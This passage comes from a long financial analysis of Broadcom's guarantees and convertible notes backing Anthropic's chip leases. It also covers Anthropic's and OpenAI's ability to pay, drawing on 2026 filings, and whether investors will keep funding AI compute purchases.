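If Anthropic issues a note during what the contract calls a Breach Period, the rate is 13 percent, and $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion over the same time. If the $42 billion limit applies only to the rent that the notes replace, Anthropic could owe Broadcom considerably more than $42 billion.

Adding interest to the principal also removes a warning sign. Lenders usually learn that a borrower is in trouble when it misses an interest payment. Anthropic has no interest payments to miss on these notes, so Broadcom's claim would keep growing on paper even if Anthropic were becoming less able to repay it.

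Broadcom appears to be charging roughly a market rate, which weakens the argument that it is using cheap credit to win sales. Outside investors in the June deal accepted 8.5 percent on the layer without Broadcom's guarantee, and they have a claim on the racks. Broadcom gets slightly more, at 9 percent, and can also convert its notes into Anthropic shares, a right for which lenders normally accept less interest.

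The value of the shares would depend on the price at which the notes convert, and Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the published contracts. If Broadcom can choose when to convert, it could wait to see how Anthropic does, then take shares if the company prospers or remain a creditor if it doesn't, since creditors are paid before shareholders when a company fails.

Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease commitment averages about $6.3 billion a quarter over five years. At that rate, $42 billion of notes would replace a little under seven quarters of rent. Rent will probably start lower and rise as the equipment arrives, in which case the notes would replace more quarters of rent early in the lease.

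Broadcom has some protection. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Some defaults, such as a missed payment, could make a large part of the lease due immediately and limit Anthropic's right to pay it with notes.

These terms stop Broadcom from having to extend more and more credit to a failing customer, but they could also make the failure worse. A lab that missed one payment because it was short of cash might then owe tens of billions of dollars and lose the notes it had been counting on. Notes remain available in at least some breaches, since the contract sets a rate for them, but Anthropic could not rely on them in a crisis.

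Broadcom might choose not to enforce the terms strictly. If it demanded all the lease payments at once and Anthropic collapsed, lenders to the two vehicles would turn to Broadcom for up to $72.5 billion. A bank with no other ties to Anthropic would be freer to insist on payment. Broadcom's different roles give it a reason to be patient, and perhaps to extend credit for longer than a careful lender would.

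Those roles also create the conflict of interest that Anthropic disclosed to investors. Higher chip prices would increase both Broadcom's revenue and the amount Anthropic needed to borrow from it.

Broadcom may never receive many of these notes, since Anthropic would have little reason to borrow at 9 percent after a large share sale. The notes are most likely to matter if the share sale disappoints or Anthropic's growth slows. Broadcom would then be lending just as other investors became reluctant.

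### Firm and possible exposure

Broadcom's promises range from a signed guarantee to a hope of future business.

| Arrangement | Most that Broadcom could lose | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| June guarantee for Anthropic | $29 billion | In force, rising as racks arrive |
| October guarantee for Anthropic | about $43.5 billion | Announced, with deliveries from 2027 |
| Notes in place of rent | $42 billion, plus interest | Agreed, but Anthropic may not use them |
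| Guarantee for OpenAI | perhaps $21 billion to $42 billion | Early talks in October 2026 |
| The rest of the 20-gigawatt programme | several hundred billion dollars | A goal without contracts |

The first two lines come to $72.5 billion, and the notes would raise the total to $114.5 billion. Broadcom is unlikely to owe or lose that much at once. The notes cover only rent that Anthropic owes to Broadcom, and in June a vehicle took over leases of that kind. If the October vehicle takes over part of the $125.2 billion lease, Anthropic will owe Broadcom less rent and need fewer notes. The guarantees apply only to delivered racks, so Broadcom's liability at the end of 2026 is far below the maximum.

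The two guarantees would probably fall due together, because both depend on Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic stops paying at the end of 2028. By then a fifth of the June deal's senior debt has been repaid, leaving $24 billion, but all $43.5 billion from the October deal is still owed. If the racks sell for 30 percent of what the vehicles borrowed, the June racks bring in about $10 billion and the October racks about $19 billion. Broadcom would have to pay the senior lenders the remaining $38 billion.

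That is less than nine months of free cash flow at the latest rate, but by then Broadcom would also have lost Anthropic's orders. Without either lab, it would have sales of roughly $102 billion a year, based on the estimate from customers' delivery plans. If it still turned 46 percent of sales into free cash flow, it would need about ten months to cover the $38 billion. It could pay, but little would be left for shareholders that year, and any notes it held from Anthropic would add to the loss.

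Credit-rating agencies took a similar view of the June deal. S&P Global Ratings called the guarantee a "debt-like obligation" that would have a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, according to a report by The Information quoted in Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. S&P's assessment covered $29 billion. Counting both guarantees fully as debt would raise Broadcom's total debt from $59.4 billion to about $132 billion.

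Broadcom's income can support a debt of that size. Broadcom (2026) expected revenue of $34.8 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 and adjusted operating income of about 66 percent of that, or $23 billion. Counting the guarantees in full is also pessimistic, because Broadcom will pay nothing on them if Anthropic keeps paying its rent.

Moody's, another rating agency, described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time. The second deal came less than five months after the first and was almost twice as large. A third, for OpenAI, was already under discussion.

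The full 20-gigawatt programme would be far larger, with about $700 billion of chip purchases at the June price, a figure The Information also used. Broadcom's guarantee is capped, but the cap covers 84 percent of the debt in the June deal, so The Information's description of the guarantee as "very limited" is generous to Broadcom.

If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of $700 billion as it did in October, its guarantees would total about $480 billion, or almost nine years of free cash flow at the latest quarter's rate. Even if Broadcom met its fiscal 2028 forecast and kept the same cash margin, the total would equal nearly four years of free cash flow, and it could meet that forecast only if the labs were still paying. Repayments on the earlier deals would reduce the total somewhat by the end of 2028, but most of the leases would have years left to run.

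A company of Broadcom's size cannot sensibly promise that much on behalf of two customers. Epoch AI expects later deals to become cheaper as lenders see the first ones perform. The programme can come close to 20 gigawatts only if that happens and lenders accept much less support from Broadcom. Lenders moved in that direction between June and October, when the guaranteed share fell from 84 to 69 percent, but the amount Broadcom guaranteed still rose by half.

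## Whether Anthropic and OpenAI can earn enough to pay

In Singapore, Tan doubted that OpenAI's sales are much of a guide to its future profit. The same doubt applies to Anthropic, whose rent Broadcom has guaranteed. Anthropic published its accounts two weeks after he spoke, when it filed to sell shares, but most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from press reports. Anthropic's accounts support Tan's doubt, but they also show that the company could pay its bills for several years without making a profit.

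### Anthropic's first three quarters of 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the three months to 30 September was $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. The figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the amended filing of 2 November. First-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

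| 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | $6.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $10.6 billion | +$974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $17.5 billion | −$567 million |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. The company added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the spring and $5.4 billion in the summer, when its costs rose by $6.9 billion.

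Anthropic attributed the summer loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8.5 percent of revenue, close to its spring margin. A 12 percent discount on the short-term capacity would also have erased the loss.

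The loss is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's business is getting worse. But the spring profit was just as fragile, since a lab this close to breaking even can move between profit and loss depending on how early it booked its computers.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges. This margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), although adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Broadcom and the lenders can reasonably use the adjusted figures, because Anthropic pays rent in cash and neither excluded cost uses any. Shareholders should prefer the margin that includes those costs, because share-based pay dilutes their stake in the company.

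The largest loss in Anthropic's filing, a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, is a poor guide to its day-to-day operations. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the issuer even though no money leaves the company. About $9 billion of the remaining $10 billion also came from outside day-to-day operations.

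### Profitable models, unprofitable years

Tan attributed OpenAI's losses to its heavy spending on training. A lab pays to train a model before it can sell it, and then pays to run the model whenever someone uses it. If customers pay more for an answer than it costs to produce, the lab makes money on that answer. It can still lose money over the year because it is also training the next model, which usually costs more.

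Suppose a lab sells each model for one year and then replaces it. Each model brings in three times what it cost to train, and running it costs 40 percent of that revenue. The first model cost $1 billion to train, the second $3 billion, and the third and fourth $9 billion each.

| Year | Sales of the current model | Cost of running it | Cost of training the next one | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
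| 1 | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 2 | $9 billion | $3.6 billion | $9 billion | −$3.6 billion |
| 3 | $27 billion | $10.8 billion | $9 billion | +$7.2 billion |

Each of the first three models earns more than it costs to train and run. The second costs $3 billion to train and $3.6 billion to run, and it earns $9 billion, so the lab makes $2.4 billion on it. But in the year it sells that model, the lab also spends $9 billion training the third, so it reports a loss. In this example, the lab makes a profit only when training costs stop rising. With these numbers, it loses money in any year when the next model costs more than 1.8 times as much to train as the current one did.

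The early losses look like a good investment only because the example assumes that the next model will sell. If the third model brought in $12 billion instead of $27 billion, the lab would lose $1.8 billion on it. Nobody could have predicted this from the second year's sales, which had tripled. To show a profit, a lab could stop training more expensive models, but it would presumably lose customers to a competitor that kept training them.

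OpenAI expects to spend more than $25 billion on training in 2026, Osmonbekov reports, which is half of its annualised revenue at the end of September. Training will probably take a larger share of its actual 2026 revenue, which may well be less than $50 billion because sales have been growing during the year. OpenAI has to run its models, pay its staff and find new customers with the rest.

OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to a Fast Company report that Osmonbekov links to. Broadcom's forecast ends in October 2028, so OpenAI expects to lose money throughout the period in which Tan expects it to become Broadcom's second-largest buyer of custom chips. If OpenAI leased chips for five years starting in 2027, it would be paying rent with investors' money or borrowings for about the first three years.

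Comparing the two labs supports Tan's claim better than OpenAI's figures do alone, because it shows that a lab with revenue of roughly this size can make either a profit or a loss. Anthropic made an operating profit in the spring, when its revenue was running at $46 billion a year, but made a loss in the summer, at $68 billion a year. OpenAI was losing money at about $50 billion a year. Tan went a little too far in saying that OpenAI's figure "doesn't tell anything" beyond potential growth, since a lender would much rather rely on rent from a company with $50 billion of sales than from one with $5 billion.

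### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its sales. In an amendment dated 10 November it put them at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. They run until 2045, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives two intermediate figures, $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The second figure presumably includes the first, which gives this timetable:

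| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The difficult years are 2028, 2029 and 2030. The average is lower after that, but computing won't necessarily become cheap for Anthropic. Its power agreements last up to 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the early 2030s many of the current chip leases will have ended, but Anthropic will still owe money for electricity and will need new chips to use it.

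Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion of the total even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google's share is the largest at $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion, and Microsoft's is much smaller at $44.9 billion. But Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If a data centre opens a year late, Anthropic therefore pays for it later, but also has to wait for whatever revenue it hoped to earn from it.

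Anthropic also owes $125.2 billion over five years on the TPU lease for which Broadcom has agreed to accept notes. If that lease is separate from the three cloud contracts, the four make up about 45 percent of all the commitments.

Other contracts are easier to leave. In July, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* described an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Payments from October 2026 would total $40 billion, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so less than $4 billion is committed at any time. SpaceX could also cancel while Anthropic still needed the capacity.

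Anthropic owns very little of what it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies build the data centres and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay, so a default would hurt many of them at once. Anthropic would also have few buildings or chips to sell if it needed cash.

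Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its computing bills stay fixed. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this mismatch could put great pressure on its margins if demand slows. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens customers use and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A business that pays by the token can use less without cancelling anything, which lowers Anthropic's revenue the same day.

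### What it has to pay with

Anthropic's public share offering closed on 20 November and raised $91.6 billion at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Broadcom, Google and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. Both sums are before fees. The announcement does not break down the $26.0 billion by buyer, but Broadcom now owns part of Anthropic without having converted any notes, which makes it one of the AI investors Tan was talking about.

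Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and rose as high as $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. One commentator told CBS News that large price swings were unsurprising because people held "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would be (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Five days later the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Someone who bought at the opening price had lost more than a quarter of their money. This looks a lot like the casino Tan described, although a few days of trading show only that investors disagree about Anthropic's value.

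The fall does not reduce the money Anthropic has already collected. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. With the proceeds of the two share sales, the total is about $264 billion, or 3.7 times the payments it has committed to make in the year from October 2026.

This changes the answer to whether Anthropic can pay. If its sales stay at $17.0 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, and 30 percent of revenue goes on staff and other costs outside the commitments, Anthropic would have about $202 billion left from its sales over those 17 quarters. Adding the $264 billion gives it $466 billion, slightly more than the $451.6 billion it has committed to spend by then.

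So Anthropic could just about meet its existing commitments until 2031 with no growth. The estimate leaves out interest and debt repayment, and it assumes Anthropic can use all of the credit, which lenders might restrict if the company looked weak. If revenue halved and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money around the beginning of 2030.

Even that is more than a year after Broadcom's forecast ends, which is reassuring for Broadcom as guarantor. Most of the senior debt from the June deal should be repaid by 2030, and repayment of the October debt should be well advanced. With the share sale complete, Anthropic also has less reason to use the $42 billion of notes.

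Broadcom needs Anthropic to grow if Tan's 2028 forecast is to come true. The 10 gigawatts that Tan hopes to deliver to Anthropic that year would cost about $350 billion at the June price. That is nearly as much as everything the lab has committed to pay from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so most of the purchase is probably not in the commitments yet. If Anthropic's sales stayed flat, it could honour the contracts it has signed but would have no money for new ones.

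### How fast sales have to grow

The five-year TPU lease averages $25 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized summer revenue was $68 billion, but it was already spending all of that on other things. Unless it cuts those costs, it has to pay for the lease out of extra sales, and only part of each extra dollar is available because serving more customers also costs money.

| Part of each extra dollar available for rent | Annual revenue needed | Increase from summer 2026 | Time needed at 10% growth a quarter |
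|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $93 billion | 37% | 10 months |
| 60 cents | $110 billion | 62% | 15 months |
| 40 cents | $130 billion | 92% | 21 months |
| 20 cents | $193 billion | 185% | 33 months |

The first row is unrealistic, but even the third requires less than a doubling of sales, and Anthropic more than doubled its sales in one quarter in the spring. The rent will also start low and rise as the equipment arrives, giving sales more time to catch up.

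The table may also be too pessimistic. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the summer, while the lease will average $6.3 billion a quarter. If the leased TPUs replaced all of the short-term capacity, Anthropic would pay only $1.3 billion more a quarter, about 8 percent of summer revenue. Anthropic has said that it wants to replace this kind of capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct, but it can do so only if demand stops exceeding the capacity it has booked.

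Paying for all of the commitments out of sales is harder. They average $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To keep them to 60 percent of revenue or less, Anthropic needs average sales of about $195 billion a year over that period, nearly three times its summer rate. If sales grew about 10 percent a quarter, they would reach that level by the spring of 2029, halfway through the period. Sales grew 47 percent in the summer quarter, so growth could slow a great deal before Anthropic had to use its savings.

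Even if Anthropic had no trouble paying its rent, its profits would have to grow many times over to justify its share price. The company said it was worth $965 billion after a funding round in May. At the closing price on 24 November, it was worth at least $1.4 trillion, which is more than 20 times its summer revenue and roughly 140 times its summer adjusted operating profit, both annualized.

Disappointing growth would therefore hurt shareholders before it hurt Broadcom as a guarantor. If Anthropic's sales grew by 5 percent a quarter, Anthropic could probably still pay Broadcom's rent from its cash, but someone who bought shares at $83 would probably lose a lot of money. Tan's warning about investors could be right even if Anthropic keeps paying Broadcom.

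OpenAI needs faster growth. Its planned purchases of more than 6.3 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 would cost about $220 billion if the racks were as expensive as Anthropic's. Spread over five years, that is $44 billion a year before interest, or 88 percent of its annualised revenue at the end of September. OpenAI also buys computing capacity unrelated to Broadcom. If it could spend a quarter of its revenue on renting Broadcom's chips, it would need annual sales of about $176 billion by the end of 2028, which requires growth of about 15 percent a quarter. Jalapeño racks may turn out to be cheaper. OpenAI could also protect itself by ordering fewer of them, but that would reduce Broadcom's sales.

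### Whether businesses get anything for their tokens

All these calculations depend on customers continuing to buy. If most businesses treat AI the way the child with $10 treats the arcade in Tan's story, much of the labs' revenue could disappear as soon as finance departments ask what the AI has achieved.

*The problem with AI buyers (and investors)* (Nusca, 2026) cites Tan's remark alongside a survey on returns from AI by the consulting firm McKinsey. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their productivity, but only 37 percent said it had contributed to their organisation's EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-down of assets. Nusca does not say how many people responded or how McKinsey chose them, so the percentages may not hold for businesses in general.

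People can easily become more productive without their employer earning more. An employee who finishes a report in three hours instead of five raises the company's profit only if the company pays for fewer hours or sells what the employee produces in the time saved. Companies often need years to reorganise work around a new technology, so some of the profit may come later. But competitors get the same tools, and some of the gain may go to customers through lower prices instead.

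The survey partly supports Tan's claim that most companies cannot find any return. Sixty-three percent of respondents could not report a contribution to profit, so "most companies" is about right. But some of them may still have seen an effect in a single department, and others may not know whether there was one. The survey also relies on people's own judgement, and someone who championed an AI project has a reason to say it worked.

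The labs' revenue depends less on how many companies are satisfied with AI than on how much those companies spend. A survey normally counts a firm that spends $10,000 on AI the same as one that spends $10 million. If the biggest spenders are mostly firms that have found a profitable use for AI, Tan could be right about most companies but wrong about the ones that supply most of the labs' revenue.

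Anthropic's figures put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent at the end of September. This means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together paying about nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue grew a little more than twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same period, nearly three-quarters of its summer revenue came from customers it already had in the summer of 2025.

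In Tan's terms, the child has come back to the arcade with $90, which is hard to explain if the first visit was a complete waste. Large customers are also becoming common. More than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million with Anthropic in the twelve months to September, and about 250 of them spent over $10 million. A pilot project at a big company can cost $1 million, but $10 million is a lot to spend on an experiment with no result.

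Retention still doesn't prove that customers are getting a return on their AI spending. It is measured in dollars, so a few very large accounts can hide the loss of many small ones. Many companies also increase their AI spending because their competitors do, and a business can expand an experiment several times before deciding that the experiment failed. A better test will come when customers have finished rolling out the tools and have to decide whether to keep paying the same amount. Anthropic has no long record of such decisions, since most of its revenue is less than a year old.

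About one in five respondents in the McKinsey survey said that operating expenses for AI, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of it. Nusca reports that Accenture, a large consulting company, decided to limit spending on Claude to $29 a month per employee. Accenture may have concluded that heavier use wasn't worth the money, or it may only have wanted to stop a few employees from running up huge bills. Either way, if many other customers set similar limits, Anthropic could keep all its customers and still miss its growth targets.

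### The optimists' reply

Optimists can accept most of Tan's criticism and still expect the labs to pay, because sales have grown so fast that even a sharp slowdown would leave enough to cover the bills. "Anthropic can afford to slow down and still have huge value," a venture capitalist told Nusca's colleague Shawn Tully before the share offering. The no-growth calculation supports the claim that Anthropic can afford to slow down, at least for its existing bills, but whether investors would still consider its value huge depends on what they paid for their shares.

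Optimists also expect AI to become cheaper to use. Lower prices could make AI worthwhile for companies that get no return from it today, and could let customers with limited budgets use more. Between the spring and the summer, Anthropic's price reductions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Extra usage therefore added about ten times as much revenue as the cuts removed.

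But the $600 million is slightly more than the quarter's operating loss, so Anthropic would have broken even with the same usage at the old prices. It may have had little choice but to cut prices, since Nolan suggests that the pressure came from competitors' price cuts. If every lab's costs fall and they all pass the savings on, businesses will get a better return on their tokens, but the labs may be no closer to a profit. The labs will gain only if their costs fall faster than their prices, or if usage grows enough to make up for thinner margins.

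Cheaper computing could produce the first of these results. At the June price, chips for one gigawatt cost about $7 billion a year over a five-year lease, before interest. Tan expects a gigawatt to bring a lab $30 billion a year in revenue, which seems to leave a lot for electricity, buildings and staff if all the capacity is earning money. Capacity used to train the next model earns nothing until that model goes on sale, so a lab that used half of its capacity for training would average $15 billion per gigawatt. It could still pay for the chips, but its profit would depend on its other costs.

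Better models could help by doing work that customers value more and by reducing the cost of research. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Eight days later it announced that it had met that definition, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. If AI does more of the research, a lab might get a better model for the same training budget, and the early losses in the numerical example would shrink.

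A lab that can improve its models faster may decide to train more of them, especially if its competitors can do the same. Training would then stay expensive, and the year the labs make a large profit could keep getting later. Broadcom would sell more chips as long as someone covered the labs' losses.

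## Whether investors will keep funding the purchases

Anthropic and OpenAI need outside funding to buy Broadcom's chips, and in the summer of 2026 even Google and Meta spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Tan said in Singapore that a lack of capital might hold AI back more than a lack of chips, memory or electricity. By early December borrowing had become more expensive and lenders had become more selective, but AI companies were still raising record sums. Tan's forecast for fiscal 2027 looks fairly safe from a shortage of capital, but his forecast for fiscal 2028 depends on hundreds of billions of dollars that the labs have yet to raise.

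### How a shortage of money differs from a shortage of chips

A new factory eases a chip shortage and keeps producing afterwards. TSMC is adding capacity, but BTW Media points out that new factories, tools and packaging lines take several years. According to 李, Tan expects wafers to become easier to get in 2028 or 2029, and electricity too as new infrastructure comes into service. Companies can usually foresee the end of these shortages, although they ease slowly.

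Money can run short much faster. Bondholders generally can't demand early repayment just because they have changed their minds, so a company can keep what it has already raised. But they can refuse to lend more at any time. Even with Nvidia as a backer, the data-centre company Firmus could not get the price it wanted for its shares, and it withdrew the offering three days before the Singapore panel.

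Before lenders refuse altogether, they usually charge more. Higher bond yields make data centres and chips more expensive to finance, and such projects may take years to earn the money back, according to 金融界's *英特尔、博通CEO警告算力基础设施需求仍将超过供应* (2026). The effect is much larger for buildings than for chips. Suppose interest rates rise by one percentage point and the borrower repays an equal part of the debt each year:

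| Purchase | Amount borrowed | Repayment period | Extra interest | Share of the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for one gigawatt | $35 billion | 5 years | $1.05 billion | 3% |
| Data centres | $10 billion | 20 years | $1.05 billion | 10.5% |

If Tan is right that a gigawatt can bring a lab $30 billion a year, paying an extra $1 billion over five years would not stop the lab from buying chips. The greater danger for Broadcom is that lenders won't lend at any reasonable rate, or that nobody finances the building for the chips.

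Physical shortages still seemed to limit purchases more than funding did in 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was renting expensive capacity from other cloud companies because it lacked enough of its own. Intel could meet only half of its orders in September, according to Deutscher. Former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger has suggested that energy may be the real limit, a view that The Next Web takes seriously. While buildings, power and chips are this scarce, more money would mostly push up their prices. Tan's claim is therefore more convincing as a prediction for 2028 than as a description of 2026.

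Lip-Bu Tan of Intel shared Hock Tan's worry about capital and gave a reason investors' returns might disappoint. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi are already "good enough" for some uses and cost less per token, according to 龙. If customers switch to them, the owners of the most expensive data centres will find it harder to repay their lenders. But Intel itself had no trouble raising money. In August it sold about $20 billion of new shares, up from the $15 billion it had planned.

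Tan Su Shan, who heads the bank DBS, said on the panel that markets are reassessing the risk of AI financing. Her job puts her in a good position to know, but banks also earn more when borrowers accept that AI loans are risky.

### Record borrowing and choosier lenders

Central banks and commercial banks count AI debt in different ways, but all of their totals are very large.

| Who counted | What they counted | Amount |
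|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | More than $680 billion |
| Bank of America | Debt issued by AI companies and projects in 2026, up to September | $635 billion |
| Bank of America | The same kinds of debt since November 2022 | $1.37 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Future leases, guarantees and contract commitments of seven companies | More than $3 trillion |
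| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debt and contractual commitments together | Just over $4 trillion |

金融界 gives the Bank of America figures. The central banks' figures come from EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), and Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) attributes the commitments to seven companies. The Fed's debt figure leaves out one kind of private sale, so it is not simply an update of Bank of America's. The $3 trillion is a total of commitments, not debt. It includes payments due many years from now, counted at their full future value, and guarantees, some of which may never cost anything.

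Almost half of the debt that Bank of America has counted since ChatGPT appeared dates from the first nine months of 2026. This is strong evidence that lenders were willing to lend, but not that they will keep lending at the same pace. Advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026). An insurer that limits how much it lends to one industry could eventually have to turn down AI companies it considers safe.

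Companies borrow at the government's interest rate plus a spread, which compensates lenders mainly for the risk of default. Between the Fed's spring and autumn reports, US government bond yields rose significantly, while spreads on investment-grade bonds hardly changed and stayed below their long-run median. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) puts the average spread at a little under 0.8 percentage points. Companies' borrowing costs therefore rose mainly because government yields did, and lenders showed little general fear of default.

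Weaker borrowers had a harder time. Brill notes that spreads widened for Oracle, a cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and the Bank of England found that weaker companies paid more to refinance their debt. These companies matter to Broadcom even when they buy nothing from it, because the labs rent many of their sites from young data-centre companies that need to borrow to finish building them.

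Lenders have also started asking for better terms. They want faster repayment and prefer completed projects to ones still under construction, according to Brill, who manages bond funds at the investment company Invesco. Brill is holding back some money because he expects a better price later. He stands to gain from saying so, since bond buyers earn more when borrowers offer higher interest rates. Still, investors who are waiting for better terms should be willing to lend to AI companies that can afford to pay more.

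In the Fed's autumn survey of people who follow financial markets, 87 percent named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in May, according to 澎湃新闻's *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (2026). But their answers also covered AI-driven cyberattacks and high share prices, so the increase doesn't measure doubts about lending alone.

The largest deals went ahead after Tan's warning. Two weeks later, Broadcom and its partners announced $63 billion of financing for Anthropic's chips, and in November Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from its two share sales. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four companies raised another $50 billion and €15 billion for data centres in the week from 29 October to 5 November. Oracle was also discussing chip financing with Apollo and Goldman Sachs in October, though talks are weaker evidence than a completed deal.

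Investors who refused Firmus's price were ready six weeks later to give Anthropic more than $100 billion. They appear to be choosing among AI companies rather than leaving the industry. That helps Anthropic, at least for now, but is less reassuring for OpenAI, which expects to lose money until 2030.

Osmonbekov mentions, as another possible sign of a squeeze, that some analysts expect AI capital spending to grow more slowly in 2027. Spending can still rise by a large dollar amount when its percentage growth slows. Alphabet's published growth rates imply that it spent about $91 billion on property and equipment in 2025, and it plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Its growth would fall from about 119 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2027, but the annual increase would fall only from about $109 billion to $100 billion.

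If hyperscalers increased their spending by only half, the market would still be very good for Broadcom, but Tan is counting on two doublings. To achieve them, Broadcom would have to take a larger share of that spending or sell much more to the labs, which is what Tan plans.

### Google and Meta no longer pay for everything from cash flow

Google and Meta can pay for Broadcom's chips themselves, but both now need outside money for part of what they are building. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the spring quarter and minus $9.1 billion in the summer quarter, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta's was minus $2.1 billion in the summer quarter, according to *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Meta's capital spending, and its profit figures are from its own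 release (Meta, 2026).

| July to September 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Operating income | $40.6 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Capital spending planned for all of 2026 | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion |

Alphabet's summer cash shortfall was less serious than it looks. Operating cash flow fell 13 percent because of changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Those items used $17.4 billion of cash, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Inventory has grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025, perhaps because Google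 now sells complete TPU systems to other companies. If so, Alphabet will recover some of the cash when customers pay.

The gap between Alphabet's planned spending and the cash from its operations is harder to explain by timing. To meet its plan, Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last three months of 2026, far more than the $42.3 billion its operations generated in the summer. Over the twelve months to September, its operations generated about $180 billion. If that grows by 13 percent, the rate for the first nine months of 2026, it will cover about $203 billion of the $300 billion planned for 2027, and Alphabet would need another $97 billion from other sources.

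Alphabet can almost certainly keep funding its purchases. It raised $84.8 billion from a share sale announced in June and, by Brill's count, issued about $80 billion of bonds in 2026. But its shareholders may be less patient than its lenders. The shares fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading when Alphabet published its summer results, partly because search advertising grew slowly. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, told investors that demand was not in doubt but that Alphabet had a "how do we pay for it" problem.

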